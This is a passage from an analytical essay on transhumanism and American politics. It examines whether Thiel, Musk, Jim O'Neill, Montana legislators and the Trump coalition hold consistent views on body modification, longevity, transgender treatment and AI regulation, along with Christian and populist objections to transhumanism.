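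On that reading, Thiel was complaining that transition changes too little, which doesn't mean he opposed it or wanted it banned. He also rejected the usual conservative objection that changing sex is unnatural, which would have been hard to reconcile with his hope of escaping natural death.

The remark is still dismissive, and it misdescribes what most transgender people want. Thiel ranks changes to the body by size, as if a transgender woman who takes hormones were seeking immortality but had stopped early. Martine Rothblatt also saw being transgender as a step towards life beyond the body, but she honoured transgender people as pioneers.

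Torres goes further and suggests that Thiel and others like him hope to make a new species that would "rule the world". Nothing in the quoted exchange is about ruling anyone. Thiel spoke of what "you" should be able to do with your own heart and mind, which is closer to Anders Sandberg's right to change oneself than to a plan for a master species. Torres does note that Thiel, when asked about uploading, said he would rather have his body than "just a computer program that simulates me". He therefore rejects the part of transhumanism that Jennifer Bilek finds most alarming.

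### The 2009 essay and the candidates

Thiel explained his politics in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the libertarian web journal Cato Unbound. In the first paragraph he opposes confiscatory taxes, totalitarianism and the idea that everyone is bound to die. Like the young Max More, he treats death and taxes as threats to the same freedom. In the second paragraph he writes, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

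His reason is that voters don't want what libertarians want. He describes the 1920s as the last decade in which an American could be optimistic about politics. Since then, he says, the number of people on welfare has grown enormously and women have gained the vote, and both groups are "notoriously tough for libertarians". He concludes that "capitalist democracy" has become a contradiction in terms, and that libertarians should stop trying to win elections and use technology to escape politics, on the internet, in space or in settlements at sea.

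Thiel is right that majorities often vote for taxes and public spending, but this makes democracy incompatible with freedom only if freedom consists mostly of low taxes and a small state. By most people's understanding of the word, women became freer when they could vote. After readers objected, Thiel added a note saying that he didn't think any class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

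The essay doesn't mention transgender people, but a principle in the note applies to them. Thiel writes that politics is "about interfering with other people's lives without their consent", and he complains that Americans go to prison for using very mild drugs. A law that stopped a willing doctor from prescribing oestrogen to an informed adult would be the same kind of interference, so Thiel has to oppose it if he still holds the principle.

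Thiel still believes that humanity should try to overcome death. In 2023 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that we should "either conquer death or at least figure out why it's impossible", and Fortune (2023) reported that he confirmed he had signed up for cryonic preservation.

Thiel's view of politics seems to have changed more, at least in practice. At the 2016 Republican convention he endorsed Donald Trump, said he was proud to be gay, and called the national argument over "who gets to use which bathroom" a distraction, asking "Who cares?" The question mattered to transgender people in North Carolina, which had passed a law that March requiring people in public buildings to use the bathroom that matched the sex on their birth certificate. But Thiel was criticising his own party for having the argument, and he didn't endorse such laws.

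Transgender Map's *Peter Thiel vs. transgender people*, a page on an advocacy site and the most hostile account of Thiel's record, says that he "has not been explicitly anti-trans in public statements". It criticizes him mainly for funding politicians, among them Trump, JD Vance, Blake Masters and Ted Cruz. In the 2022 elections, Thiel gave more than $10 million each to groups supporting Vance and Masters for the Senate. Vance won, and in July 2023 he introduced a bill to make it a crime for doctors to give minors gender treatment.

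This is an alliance in the sense used for the longevity club and the church. A donor who funds a candidate supports the candidate's whole platform, including any positions he doesn't want. Thiel's donations show that these candidates' views on transgender people did not deter him, but they don't show that he shared those views. Some evidence suggests he didn't. Transgender Map quotes a Vanity Fair report that in 2023 he decided to stop funding candidates, "reportedly voicing frustration over the right's attacks on abortion and transgender rights". That report relies on people who described his thinking, not on a public statement.

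Thiel's own words favour adults' freedom to get treatment. He does not appear to have commented publicly on hormones for minors or on who should pay for treatment. He has said only one thing about recognition, which is that the bathroom dispute was a distraction. A critic can still argue that he is responsible for what his candidates did in office. But Vance's bill concerned minors, and the principle of morphological freedom does not settle whether minors should have treatment, so Thiel could have fully agreed with the bill without being inconsistent.

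### Musk's implants and the transhumanist label

Musk has said far more than Thiel about transgender people, and much of it is hostile. He is relevant to this argument because of Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016 with scientists and engineers. Surgeons set its implant into the skull, and 1,024 electrodes on very thin threads pick up signals from nearby nerve cells. Software translates the signals into cursor movements. The first human patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and used it to play chess.

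Musk hopes Neuralink's brain implant will be more than a medical device. He has argued for years that people are already cyborgs, because their phones and computers work as extensions of their minds. In his view, the connection is too slow, especially because people type with their thumbs much more slowly than they read. He thinks a much faster direct link to the brain would give humans a better chance of keeping up with AI. When he presented Neuralink's work in July 2019, he said its long-term aim was symbiosis with AI and stressed that the implant would be optional.

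Healthy people who put electrodes in their brains to think faster would be doing what transhumanists recommend, and Musk's assurance that the implants would be voluntary is close to morphological freedom. But he doesn't appear to have ever accepted the label "transhumanist". In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Google's co-founder Larry Page accuses Musk of favouring his own species over intelligent machines, and Musk replies that yes, he is pro-human. Musk has also spoken against the oldest transhumanist hope, telling Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, in March 2022 that people shouldn't try to live for a very long time. He said most people never change their minds, so society would stagnate if they didn't die.

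It would be unfair to accuse Musk of betraying a philosophy he hasn't adopted, but he can still contradict his own statements.

### Musk on treatment, words and schools

In December 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that he "absolutely" supported trans people but found all the pronouns an "esthetic nightmare". In April 2023, when he owned the site, he wrote that any parent or doctor who "sterilizes a child before they are a consenting adult" should go to prison for life.

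Musk demanded an extremely severe punishment, but only for the treatment of minors, and his phrase "consenting adult" implied that an adult might consent. That is compatible with voluntary brain implants for adults. The weak point in his statement is the word "sterilizes". Removing the ovaries or testicles does sterilise a patient, but surgeons very rarely do this to minors. Hormones may reduce fertility. Puberty blockers delay puberty, which normally resumes if the child stops taking them, though a child who goes straight from early blockers to hormones may never become fertile. Musk told the psychologist Jordan Peterson in July 2024 that blockers were simply "sterilization drugs", which treats a serious risk of one course of treatment as the purpose of the drugs.

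Musk was also talking about his own family. His daughter Vivian Wilson changed her name and legal gender in 2022, soon after turning 18, and told the court she no longer wished to be related to him. Musk told Peterson that people had tricked him during the pandemic into signing papers for her treatment by warning that she might kill herself. He said he had lost his son, "killed by the woke mind virus", and had vowed to destroy it.

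Wilson replied within days in an interview with NBC News. She said that her father hadn't been tricked and had known about the possible side effects when he agreed. She described him as cold, quick to anger and largely absent from her childhood. She added that she was 20 and an adult, and that her own choices should define her life.

In both accounts, Musk consented to the treatment. By his own description of the drugs, he had therefore once agreed to something for which he later wanted parents jailed for life. If others deceived him, he could say that the penalty he proposed is meant for parents who know what they are doing. If Wilson is right that he understood the treatment, he has changed his mind. Neither account proves that he held conflicting views at the same time. But Wilson's account would be a problem for that penalty, because it would mean that a parent could consent in good faith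 and only later conclude that the treatment was wrong.

Musk's statements about words are harder to reconcile. On 2 June 2023 he wrote that not using someone's preferred pronouns was "at most rude" and broke no laws. He added that he used people's preferred pronouns as a matter of good manners. Less than three weeks later he announced that Twitter would treat "cis" and "cisgender", which describe people who aren't transgender, as slurs. From May 2024, some users who tried to post these words saw a warning.

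Musk classed the words "cis" and "cisgender" as slurs, but he treated calling a transgender woman a man as rude at worst. In both cases someone objects to another person's description of their gender, so if free speech protects calling a transgender woman a man, it also protects calling someone "cis". Musk could say that he was objecting to people who use "cis" as an insult, as some do, and his announcement did begin with a warning about repeated, targeted harassment. But he did not limit the classification to insulting uses.

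Musk's public references to Wilson as his son also conflict with his statement thirteen months earlier that he uses people's preferred pronouns out of good manners. He hasn't said whether he is making an exception for his own child or has given up the practice.

On 15 July 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity without the pupil's permission. The next day Musk called it "the final straw" and said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX, his rocket company, to Texas. He argued that such laws attacked families. His quarrel with California, like the matters described above, does not concern morphological freedom.

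The law concerns what schools must tell parents, not medical treatment, and a doctor in California still generally needs a parent's agreement before giving hormones to a minor. Someone who thinks adults may do as they like with their own brains can believe either that parents should know what their children tell a teacher or that a frightened child should be able to confide in one. Musk's position on the law fits his other views about minors, but he wants parents to know more and also wants the state to imprison them for one of the decisions they might make with that knowledge.

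Musk has taken a strict position on minors and several conflicting positions on language. In the statements above, he does not call for a ban on hormones or surgery for adults, which would contradict his offer of voluntary implants.

### Jim O'Neill at the health department

Of the three men, only O'Neill has held an office with direct power over medicine. He first worked at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from 2002 to 2008. He then joined Clarium Capital, an investment fund, and later became chief executive of the Thiel Foundation, according to the Milken Institute's *Jim O'Neill*. He also ran the SENS Research Foundation, which worked on rejuvenation. The Foresight Institute's *Jim ONeill* dates his term as deputy secretary of HHS from June 2025 to February 2026. From August 2025 he was also acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

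Longevity campaigners were delighted. Dylan Livingston, founder of the lobbying group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, described O'Neill as "kind of one of us" shortly before O'Neill took office (Hamzelou, 2025, *Meet Jim O'Neill, the longevity enthusiast*).

They had reason to be optimistic because of what O'Neill had said as a private citizen. In a 2014 speech he proposed that the Food and Drug Administration approve drugs once their makers had shown them to be safe, and leave the question of whether they worked until patients were already using them at their own risk. This would greatly help companies that work on ageing, since a trial to show that a pill adds ten years to human life would take decades.

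As deputy secretary he kept some of that language. In Milken Institute's *Toward a Healthier Tomorrow* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation that November, he said that health officials had lost trust by telling people whatever would get them to comply. He recommended "treating our fellow citizens like adults", giving them all the information and "letting people make their own decisions". But he was talking about advice on things like food and vaccines. Asked what success would look like over the next twelve months, he named dietary guidelines and faster drug approvals, and also mentioned research on nutrition, chronic disease and autism. He never brought up ageing or longer lives, although faster approvals would help longevity companies along with everyone else.

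On 18 December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced measures against what it called "sex-rejecting procedures", meaning puberty blockers, hormones and surgery that aim to match a young person's body to a gender identity different from their sex. HHS (2025) proposed to bar hospitals that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, from performing these procedures on anyone under 18, and to stop federal Medicaid money from paying for them.

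The hospital rule would restrict privately paid treatment as well as withdraw a subsidy. A hospital that gets half its income from the two programmes would have to stop treating teenagers whose parents pay privately or risk losing that half. Since nearly all American hospitals take part, the result would be close to a national ban on hospital treatment for minors. O'Neill had taken the opposite position on junk food in his November conversation. He was pleased that some states had stopped paying for it with food benefits, and added that "of course, we're not banning it".

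O'Neill can answer that junk food and hormones are different, and that adults are different from children. The second answer is a good one, because his 2014 proposal let patients accept a risk for themselves and didn't commit him to letting a fourteen-year-old do the same. Mehmet Oz, who ran Medicare and Medicaid, complained in the same announcement that the procedures had "no reliable evidence of benefit". If O'Neill still believes what he said in 2014, he can't use that complaint against treatment for adults, because he wanted adults to have drugs before anyone had proved a benefit.

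The Biden administration had tried to bring gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their body doesn't match their gender identity, under a law that protects disabled people from discrimination. In the same announcement, HHS proposed to exclude it unless it results from a physical impairment. O'Neill, commenting on this proposal, said that Congress had never meant the law to "require health care providers or health programs to support transgender surgeries for minors".

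His defence mentions only minors, but the definition in the release has no age limit. As the release describes the change, a 40-year-old man whose clinic turned him away because of his dysphoria would also lose an argument against that refusal. The man would still be free to go to another clinic, so the change doesn't violate a right against interference, but it conflicts with the protection against discrimination that Sandberg wanted to add to that right.

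O'Neill also took a position on recognition at the press conference. "Men can never become women," he said in a clip that PBS broadcast, and he said the same of women becoming men. The statement doesn't forbid anything, and a surgeon might agree with it and still operate on adults who want a different body.

His remarks a month later are harder to reconcile with his old job. Speaking to an anti-abortion meeting on 24 January 2026, O'Neill traced abortion and "the blurring of lines between sexes" to "a hatred for nature as it was designed" (prepared text in O'Neill (2026), *'NO HUMAN RIGHT TO ABORTION'*). In another passage, which The Daily Signal also published, he presented the department's policy on minors as affirming human dignity.

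Ageing is part of nature. If nature's design is a reason to leave bodies alone, it is also a reason not to rejuvenate them, and so an objection to the SENS Research Foundation's work. O'Neill could reply that ageing is damage, like rust on a car, and that repairing a body is different from redesigning it. Many people who work on longevity see it that way. The distinction allows a treatment that keeps a woman of 80 as healthy as she was at 30. It is harder to apply to a treatment that keeps her alive to 300, because no human body has ever lasted that long and there is no earlier condition to restore.

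An advocate of longer life can consistently support repairing the body but oppose changing it further. He wouldn't be a transhumanist in More's sense, though, because More denies that people owe any allegiance to human nature. O'Neill's speech illustrates that someone can want to cure ageing without accepting the rest of the transhumanist programme.

### Montana's experimental clinics and its ban

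In the spring of 2023, Montana's legislature passed two bills that seem to follow opposite principles. One widened the state's "right to try" law, which had let dying patients take drugs that federal regulators hadn't approved. The new version let any patient, dying or not, ask for an experimental drug if a health provider recommended it, the drug had passed a phase 1 trial, and its maker was willing to supply it.

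A phase 1 trial usually involves a few dozen people and is meant to find a tolerable dose. It can't show whether a drug works, and it can miss serious harm. Even if none of 30 volunteers has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. In 2025 Montana went further and created a licence for clinics that offer such drugs, on condition that they set aside 2% of their profits to help Montana residents afford the drugs. Livingston's alliance lobbied for the law, hoping that people would travel to Montana for anti-ageing treatments.

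The other 2023 bill banned treating minors' gender dysphoria with puberty blockers, hormones or surgery. Doctors who broke the ban would lose their licences for at least a year. The bill also barred state employees who look after children from promoting "social transitioning", such as a new name or different clothes.

The ban's supporters have a strong defence against the charge of hypocrisy. Unlike an adult, a child of 13 can't reliably read a consent form, weigh a one-in-ten risk against what she hopes to gain, and live with the result. She may also want something different at 25. Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults for the same reason. A legislator who voted for both bills could say that adults may experiment on themselves but not on children.

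Age explains only part of the difference between the two laws, so this defence only partly answers the charge. The ban allows doctors to give the same puberty blockers to children whose puberty has started too early, and hormones to children born with certain disorders of sexual development. Because the ban depends on the purpose of the treatment, its supporters need to show that the drugs do more harm, or less good, when doctors use them for gender dysphoria.

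They have some evidence. The Cass Review, which the paediatrician Hilary Cass wrote for England's health service in 2024, found the research on benefits weak. But by HHS's count, nearly 14,000 American minors had some form of this treatment between 2019 and 2023, and doctors have prescribed blockers for early puberty since the 1980s. Doctors know far more about the safety of these drugs than about a compound that 30 volunteers took last year. So the label "experimental" alone can't explain why one law allows treatment that the other bans.

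Parental consent is a further difficulty, because right-to-try laws commonly follow a model bill that lets a parent sign for a child. If Montana's law works this way, a mother could approve a barely tested drug for her son's muscle disease but not hormones for her daughter's dysphoria, even if the daughter, both parents and the doctor all agreed. A legislator might distinguish the two cases because muscle disease kills. That was a good reason while the law covered only terminal illness, but it weakened when the legislature removed that limit.

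The courts ruled on other grounds. District judge Jason Marks suspended the ban in September 2023, days before it was due to take effect. He doubted that its real purpose was to protect children. Montana's Supreme Court upheld the suspension in December 2024, and Marks struck the ban down in May 2025.

These rulings rest on Montana's 1972 constitution, which contains an explicit right to privacy. In a 1999 abortion case, the state's Supreme Court held that this right lets people make medical decisions about their own bodies with a health provider of their choice, free from government interference. The constitution also gives minors the same fundamental rights as adults, unless a law restricting those rights increases their protection. The federal constitution has no such clauses, and in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's similar ban on hormones for minors.

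The right that Montana's judges described is close to morphological freedom. It protects both a patient who wants to change her body and a doctor willing to help. The state's lawyers were arguing to limit this right while longevity campaigners were counting on the legislature to extend it.

The tension between these two laws, however, doesn't prove that any individual legislator held inconsistent views. A member who voted for wider access and against the ban was consistent. One who voted for both laws can point to the difference between adults and children, though that argument has the gaps just described. It also doesn't apply to a third law from the same session, which defined everyone in Montana, including adults, as either male or female under state law. That law left people free to take hormones, but the state would have kept classifying them by the body they were born with. A judge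 struck it down in 2024.

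## The alliance with religious and populist conservatives

Montana's Republican-led legislature gave longevity campaigners wider access to experimental drugs and gave religious conservatives a ban on gender treatment for minors. Donald Trump offered a similar bargain nationally in 2024, and technology investors, conservative Christians and nationalists helped him win a second term, although they wanted quite different things from him.

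### What each side wanted

The investors' stated reasons were mostly about money and regulation. In July 2024, the same month Elon Musk endorsed Trump, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would also back Trump. They complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its plans for regulating AI, and a proposed tax on the unrealized capital gains of very rich people. None of these complaints is specifically transhumanist, and rich business owners in other industries might have shared the one about taxes.

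Conservative Christians wanted sympathetic judges, limits on abortion and gender treatment, and protection for religious institutions. Judges Trump appointed in his first term had helped end the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. About eight in ten white evangelical voters supported him in 2024. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and host of the podcast *War Room*, was the nationalists' best-known spokesman. He wanted much less immigration and a government that sides with American workers against large companies.

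JD Vance, the vice president, worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms and became a Catholic in 2019. In an essay on his conversion, he wrote that meeting Thiel had undermined his assumption that clever people were atheists. In March 2025 he told a conference held by Andreessen's firm that he was a "proud member of both tribes", meaning the techno-optimists and the populists. He argued that cheap foreign labour discourages companies from innovating, so restricting immigration and developing technology go together.

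Vance has a point about farms and factories, where an employer who can't hire cheaply may buy a machine instead. But this doesn't help the worker whom the machine replaces. It also doesn't settle whether companies should hire foreign engineers to design the machines, which the allies had already quarrelled about before Trump took office.

### Visas for skilled workers

On 22 December 2024 Trump named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born investor who had worked at Andreessen's firm, as an adviser on AI. The activist Laura Loomer attacked the choice because Krishnan wanted to remove the limits on how many people from each country can become permanent residents. The quarrel soon spread to the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Musk wrote that he and many of the people who built his companies were in America because of the visa, and promised to "go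 to war" for it. Bannon replied in January that he would have Musk run out of Trump's circle by inauguration day.

Trump took Musk's side at first, telling the *New York Post* that he had always liked the visas. But on 19 September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers abroad. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. The fee looks like a victory for Bannon, although Musk had also conceded during the quarrel that the programme was "broken" and proposed making foreign workers more expensive to hire than Americans. In November Trump annoyed the nationalists by telling Fox News that the country lacked people with certain talents.

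Each side's position was consistent, since an employer can want to hire the best engineers from anywhere and a nationalist can want to keep the jobs for citizens. Transhumanism has no bearing on the dispute, because the hope of living much longer is compatible with any opinion about visas.

### State laws on AI

The dispute over AI laws was harder to settle by compromise. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including the investor David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back in their race with China.

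Bannon and many Republican governors campaigned against the clause. Tennessee's Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, wanted to keep her state's 2024 law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

The technologists' allies tried again that autumn with a defence bill and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order also directed his advisers to draft a federal law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws but let states keep protecting children.

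By then the opposition included many religious conservatives. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump that they welcomed powerful AI tools but not machines that nobody knows how to control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, lists organisations including the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside the Progressive Democrats of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation.

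In June, Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) named Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, as a leading conservative critic of AI. Raw Story is a partisan site with an interest in Republican quarrels, and "losing" is a strong word when the president still sided with the technologists. But the Senate's vote shows that their influence over the White House did not extend to Congress.

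### Fertility treatment

Many technology investors and religious conservatives agree that Americans should have more children but disagree about how. Doctors who perform IVF usually create more embryos than they transfer and freeze or discard the rest. Anyone who thinks an embryo is a person must regard discarding it as a killing. Companies that sell embryo selection sharpen this disagreement because their customers need several embryos to choose from.

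In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under a state law on wrongful death. Several clinics paused IVF treatment until the legislature protected them from lawsuits in March. In June the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged couples to consider the moral problems with IVF. Trump, by contrast, promised in August that the government or insurers would pay for it.

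He kept only part of the promise. In October 2025 he announced a deal with a manufacturer to cut the price of fertility drugs, and guidance to help employers offer fertility benefits separately from ordinary health insurance, but he didn't require anyone to pay for treatment. America's Catholic bishops still objected to his promoting a procedure that destroys or freezes embryos.

Vance comes closest to inconsistency in this dispute. The Catholic Church teaches that IVF is wrong, and Vance, a Catholic, has said that he supports access to it. A Catholic politician can reply that the law needn't forbid everything his church condemns. That is a good defence of keeping IVF legal, but a weaker defence of an administration that advertises cheaper drugs for it. Vance's position is consistent if he rejects the church's teaching on IVF, as many American Catholics do, but if he accepts it, he has to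 explain why his government encourages something he believes is wrong.

### Bannon and Allen on transhumanism

Bannon's objection goes well beyond jobs. He employed a writer, Joe Allen, as *War Room*'s "transhumanism editor", and wrote the foreword to Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023). Allen describes transhumanism as a merger of humanity with machines that began with the smartphone. Allen, who studied religion at university, thinks transhumanism resembles one, with technology as its highest power and immortality as its promise. He expects a small class of owners to direct the merger while everyone else comes under pressure to join. Bannon calls the resulting order "techno-feudalism", in which most people would be the serfs of a few companies.

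Counting every smartphone user as a convert to transhumanism seems a stretch, but Allen's opponents make similarly broad claims. Sam Altman wrote that the merge between humans and machines had begun with phones, and Musk says that people are already cyborgs. Such a broad description doesn't identify what is wrong with transhumanism. A grandmother who uses a phone to call her family has not accepted any creed, so Allen needs an objection to brain implants that doesn't also apply to her phone use.

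Allen is concerned that people will be pressured to get implants. If employers come to prefer workers who have them, a person who refuses may lose her living even though no law compels her. Morphological freedom includes the right not to change one's body, and Anders Sandberg wanted the law to protect people who exercise that right. Allen and Sandberg could therefore support the same law against discrimination, even though Allen hopes nobody will get an implant and Sandberg hopes many people will.

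The technologists have mostly answered a different charge. Vance and Sacks talk about wages and China, and Andreessen argues that slower progress leads to more deaths. Musk has mainly answered that Neuralink's implants would be optional and would help people keep up with AI. But on 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

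*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reports that many readers took Musk's post to mean that machines should replace humanity. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't say that humans should die out, and a person could hope that superintelligence will reach the stars while humans flourish on Earth. But Altman had used the same metaphor for the fate he wanted humans to avoid, and the metaphor fits badly with Musk's earlier reply to Larry Page that he was pro-human. The quotation was very convenient for Bannon.

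### The body as a gift

Bannon and Allen object mainly to what powerful people will do with the technology. Christian theologians have an objection that would still apply if everyone had equal access to it and nobody felt pressure to use it. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* gives the fullest recent statement of this objection. The International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians, wrote it between 2022 and 2025, and the Vatican published it in March 2026 with the pope's approval.

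The commission starts from the belief that God gives each person a life and a body. This gift is also a task, since people have to work out who they are and what to do with their lives, but they do so in a body they did not choose, with its sex, its weaknesses and its need of other people. The theologians want people to see their sexed bodies as "a gift and not as a prison", and not as material to modify. They therefore reject both changing sex and escaping the body, much as Jennifer Bilek does on secular grounds.

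They praise better diagnosis and treatment and say the desire to surpass oneself is part of human nature. But like the longevity advocates who would repair the body without redesigning it, they have trouble deciding whether a pill that slows ageing is treatment or enhancement. The commission asks how far enhancement may go and answers that it must serve the good of the human being, but this does not settle whether such a pill is acceptable.

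Transhumanists look for endless life within this world, a hope the commission calls "both naive and arrogant", while Christians expect God to raise the dead, body included, to a life with him. In the theologians' view, no number of extra years would satisfy people, because what they really want is infinite and they can find it only in God.

This is a much better argument against relying on longevity research for salvation than against doing the research. A woman who takes a drug and lives to 150 will still die, and if Christians are right God can raise her as easily as someone who died at 80. The argument is strongest against uploading, because Christians who expect the body to rise can't treat it as a container for the mind. The commission adds that the risen body keeps its sex.

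The theologians also make a social objection that has little to do with the afterlife. Enhancement might divide humanity into a superior class and a "primitive" remainder, and nobody has explained who would decide which group each person belongs to. They worry especially about disabled people, because they regard dependence on others as part of every human life. James Hughes also fears a divided humanity, but he would respond by giving everyone the technology.

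In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) discusses transhumanism in a chapter on technology and domination. He compares the movement's varieties to an "archipelago of conceptual islands", and warns that people may start to justify "necessary sacrifices" of the most vulnerable in the name of improving the species. Max More's principles forbid such sacrifices, because he rejected coercion even for the good of the whole. The warning applies better to people who value the progress of civilisation above the individuals in it, as some effective accelerationists seem to.

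Evangelicals have made a similar case. In *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?*, Albert Mohler (2025), who heads a Southern Baptist seminary, calls the transhumanists' hopes a substitute for Christianity that can't deliver what Christianity offers. His best evidence comes from Thiel, who told Ross Douthat that Christians fault transhumanism for changing the body but not the soul.

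### Christian transhumanists

Some Christians consider transhumanism compatible with their faith. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, draws on a Mormon teaching that people can become like God. A broader Christian Transhumanist Association followed in the next decade. Its members think God may intend people to use technology to heal the sick and renew the world.

Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity* is a surprisingly warm reply to Leo's encyclical. It agrees that AI development is becoming reckless and that contempt for the human condition could make some lives seem worth less than others. It also welcomes Leo's statement that God calls human beings to transcend themselves through love. But it argues that Christian humanism, which it regards as a Renaissance philosophy, may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, and that Christian transhumanism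 has them, though it doesn't say what they are. One sympathetic reader asked why people should become "more than human" instead of "more fully human", as if God's creation had not been enough.

A Christian can consistently be a transhumanist if she believes that God made human nature unfinished and left people to work on it, but not if she believes, as the commission does, that human nature has a form people must keep. The Bible doesn't mention brain implants, so both groups have to argue from more general beliefs about creation.

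### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel calls himself a Christian and has turned the religious argument against critics of technology. In September 2025 he began a lecture series in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power over the world before it ends. He later spoke in Paris and Rome, and gave four weekly lectures in Nashville starting on 28 September 2026.

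Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous, but he is more afraid of the tyranny that fear of them might produce. Because these dangers cross borders, he argues, frightened people will want an authority that can stop research everywhere. Such an authority would have to watch every laboratory, and nobody could escape it by moving to another country. People would welcome it anyway, because it would offer what the First Letter to the Thessalonians calls "peace and safety".

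In San Francisco, Peter Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, according to recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*. He named as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel once funded.

Thiel's argument about world government has some force against Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty that the great powers would enforce by bombing data centres. It has very little force against the laws that Americans have been fighting over, such as Tennessee's protection for singers. In that dispute, states were setting their own rules, and the technologists wanted a single authority to decide instead.

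Even where Thiel is right that fear could produce a tyranny, he needs to weigh that risk against the risk that AI kills everyone. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, a world police force would be an absurd remedy. If it is one in five, many people would accept a good deal of policing, and they might hope to overthrow a tyrant later, whereas extinction would be permanent.

In Nashville, Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and that Leo needed to distract people from the church's sexual abuse scandals. Tuddenham (2026) reports these remarks in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, using recordings of the first two lectures that Politico obtained. In the passages she quotes, Thiel offered no evidence for Leo's supposed motive. The timing also counts against it, because the Vatican's theologians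 took up AI in 2022, three years before Leo's election.

Thiel disagrees with the Vatican about government. The International Theological Commission says that protecting land, air and water requires international institutions that are "sufficiently authoritative and just". Thiel sees that kind of authority as the danger. Bannon would probably agree with him, since nationalists also dislike global institutions. But Bannon can still want Congress to regulate AI, because a national law doesn't create a world government.

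Catholic commentators and Italian politicians objected to Thiel's lectures in Rome, and Universal Life Church's *Why Some Catholics Want Peter Thiel Burned at the Stake* reports that the pope's adviser on AI reacted with talk of fire and a stake. Tuddenham notes the complaint that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, though it could serve his interests and still be sound.

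Jill Smiley's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026), published in Baptist News Global, suggests that Thiel himself fits the description of the Antichrist because he has extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The comparison is partly a joke at his expense, but it exposes a gap in his own account of the Antichrist. A tyrant would need surveillance tools, and private companies are building them whether or not anyone regulates AI.

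Motycka complains in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that after about six hours of political, economic and religious history, Thiel had still not delivered what he promised.

### Bannon's new allies

By September 2026 Bannon was looking for help outside the coalition. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, appeared at a summit in Washington to call for curbs on AI. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's proposals as far apart. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, Bannon also joined progressives who want to restrict data centres, setting aside their disagreements over immigration because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future.

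Like Thiel and the evangelicals, Bannon the nationalist and Sanders the socialist are now working together without adopting each other's views. This does not make them hypocrites, just as working with people who reject their hopes does not make the technologists hypocrites. Most members of Trump's coalition hold coherent views that conflict with those of other members. They could cooperate despite this while each group sought a separate reward, such as judges for one and lighter regulation of cryptocurrency for another. They came into open conflict when the government had to choose one rule for everybody, as it did over state AI laws.

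Each group may still have made a bad bargain. Conservative Christians helped elect a president who promotes IVF and has tried to block state AI laws. He also taxes the foreign engineers of the investors who helped elect him. Both groups could answer that his opponent would have given them less. Neither group as a whole has left the coalition, and Thiel still has close ties to Trump and Vance.

The technologists also no longer agree with one another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and both Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Tuddenham observes that Thiel's hard line now sets him apart from the people who build the technology. Musk has moved closer to Steve Bannon, the nationalist who promised to drive him out of Washington, at least on the pace of AI.

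## The claim that these movements form one ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think that technologists who disagree about how fast to develop AI still share an ideology. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is the philosopher who criticised Peter Thiel's remarks about transforming the body. Torres once gave talks at longtermist organisations and, in the Truthdig article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, recalls having been a "true believer" until about 2019. In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday, arguing that seven movements belong together, that the bundle grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can.

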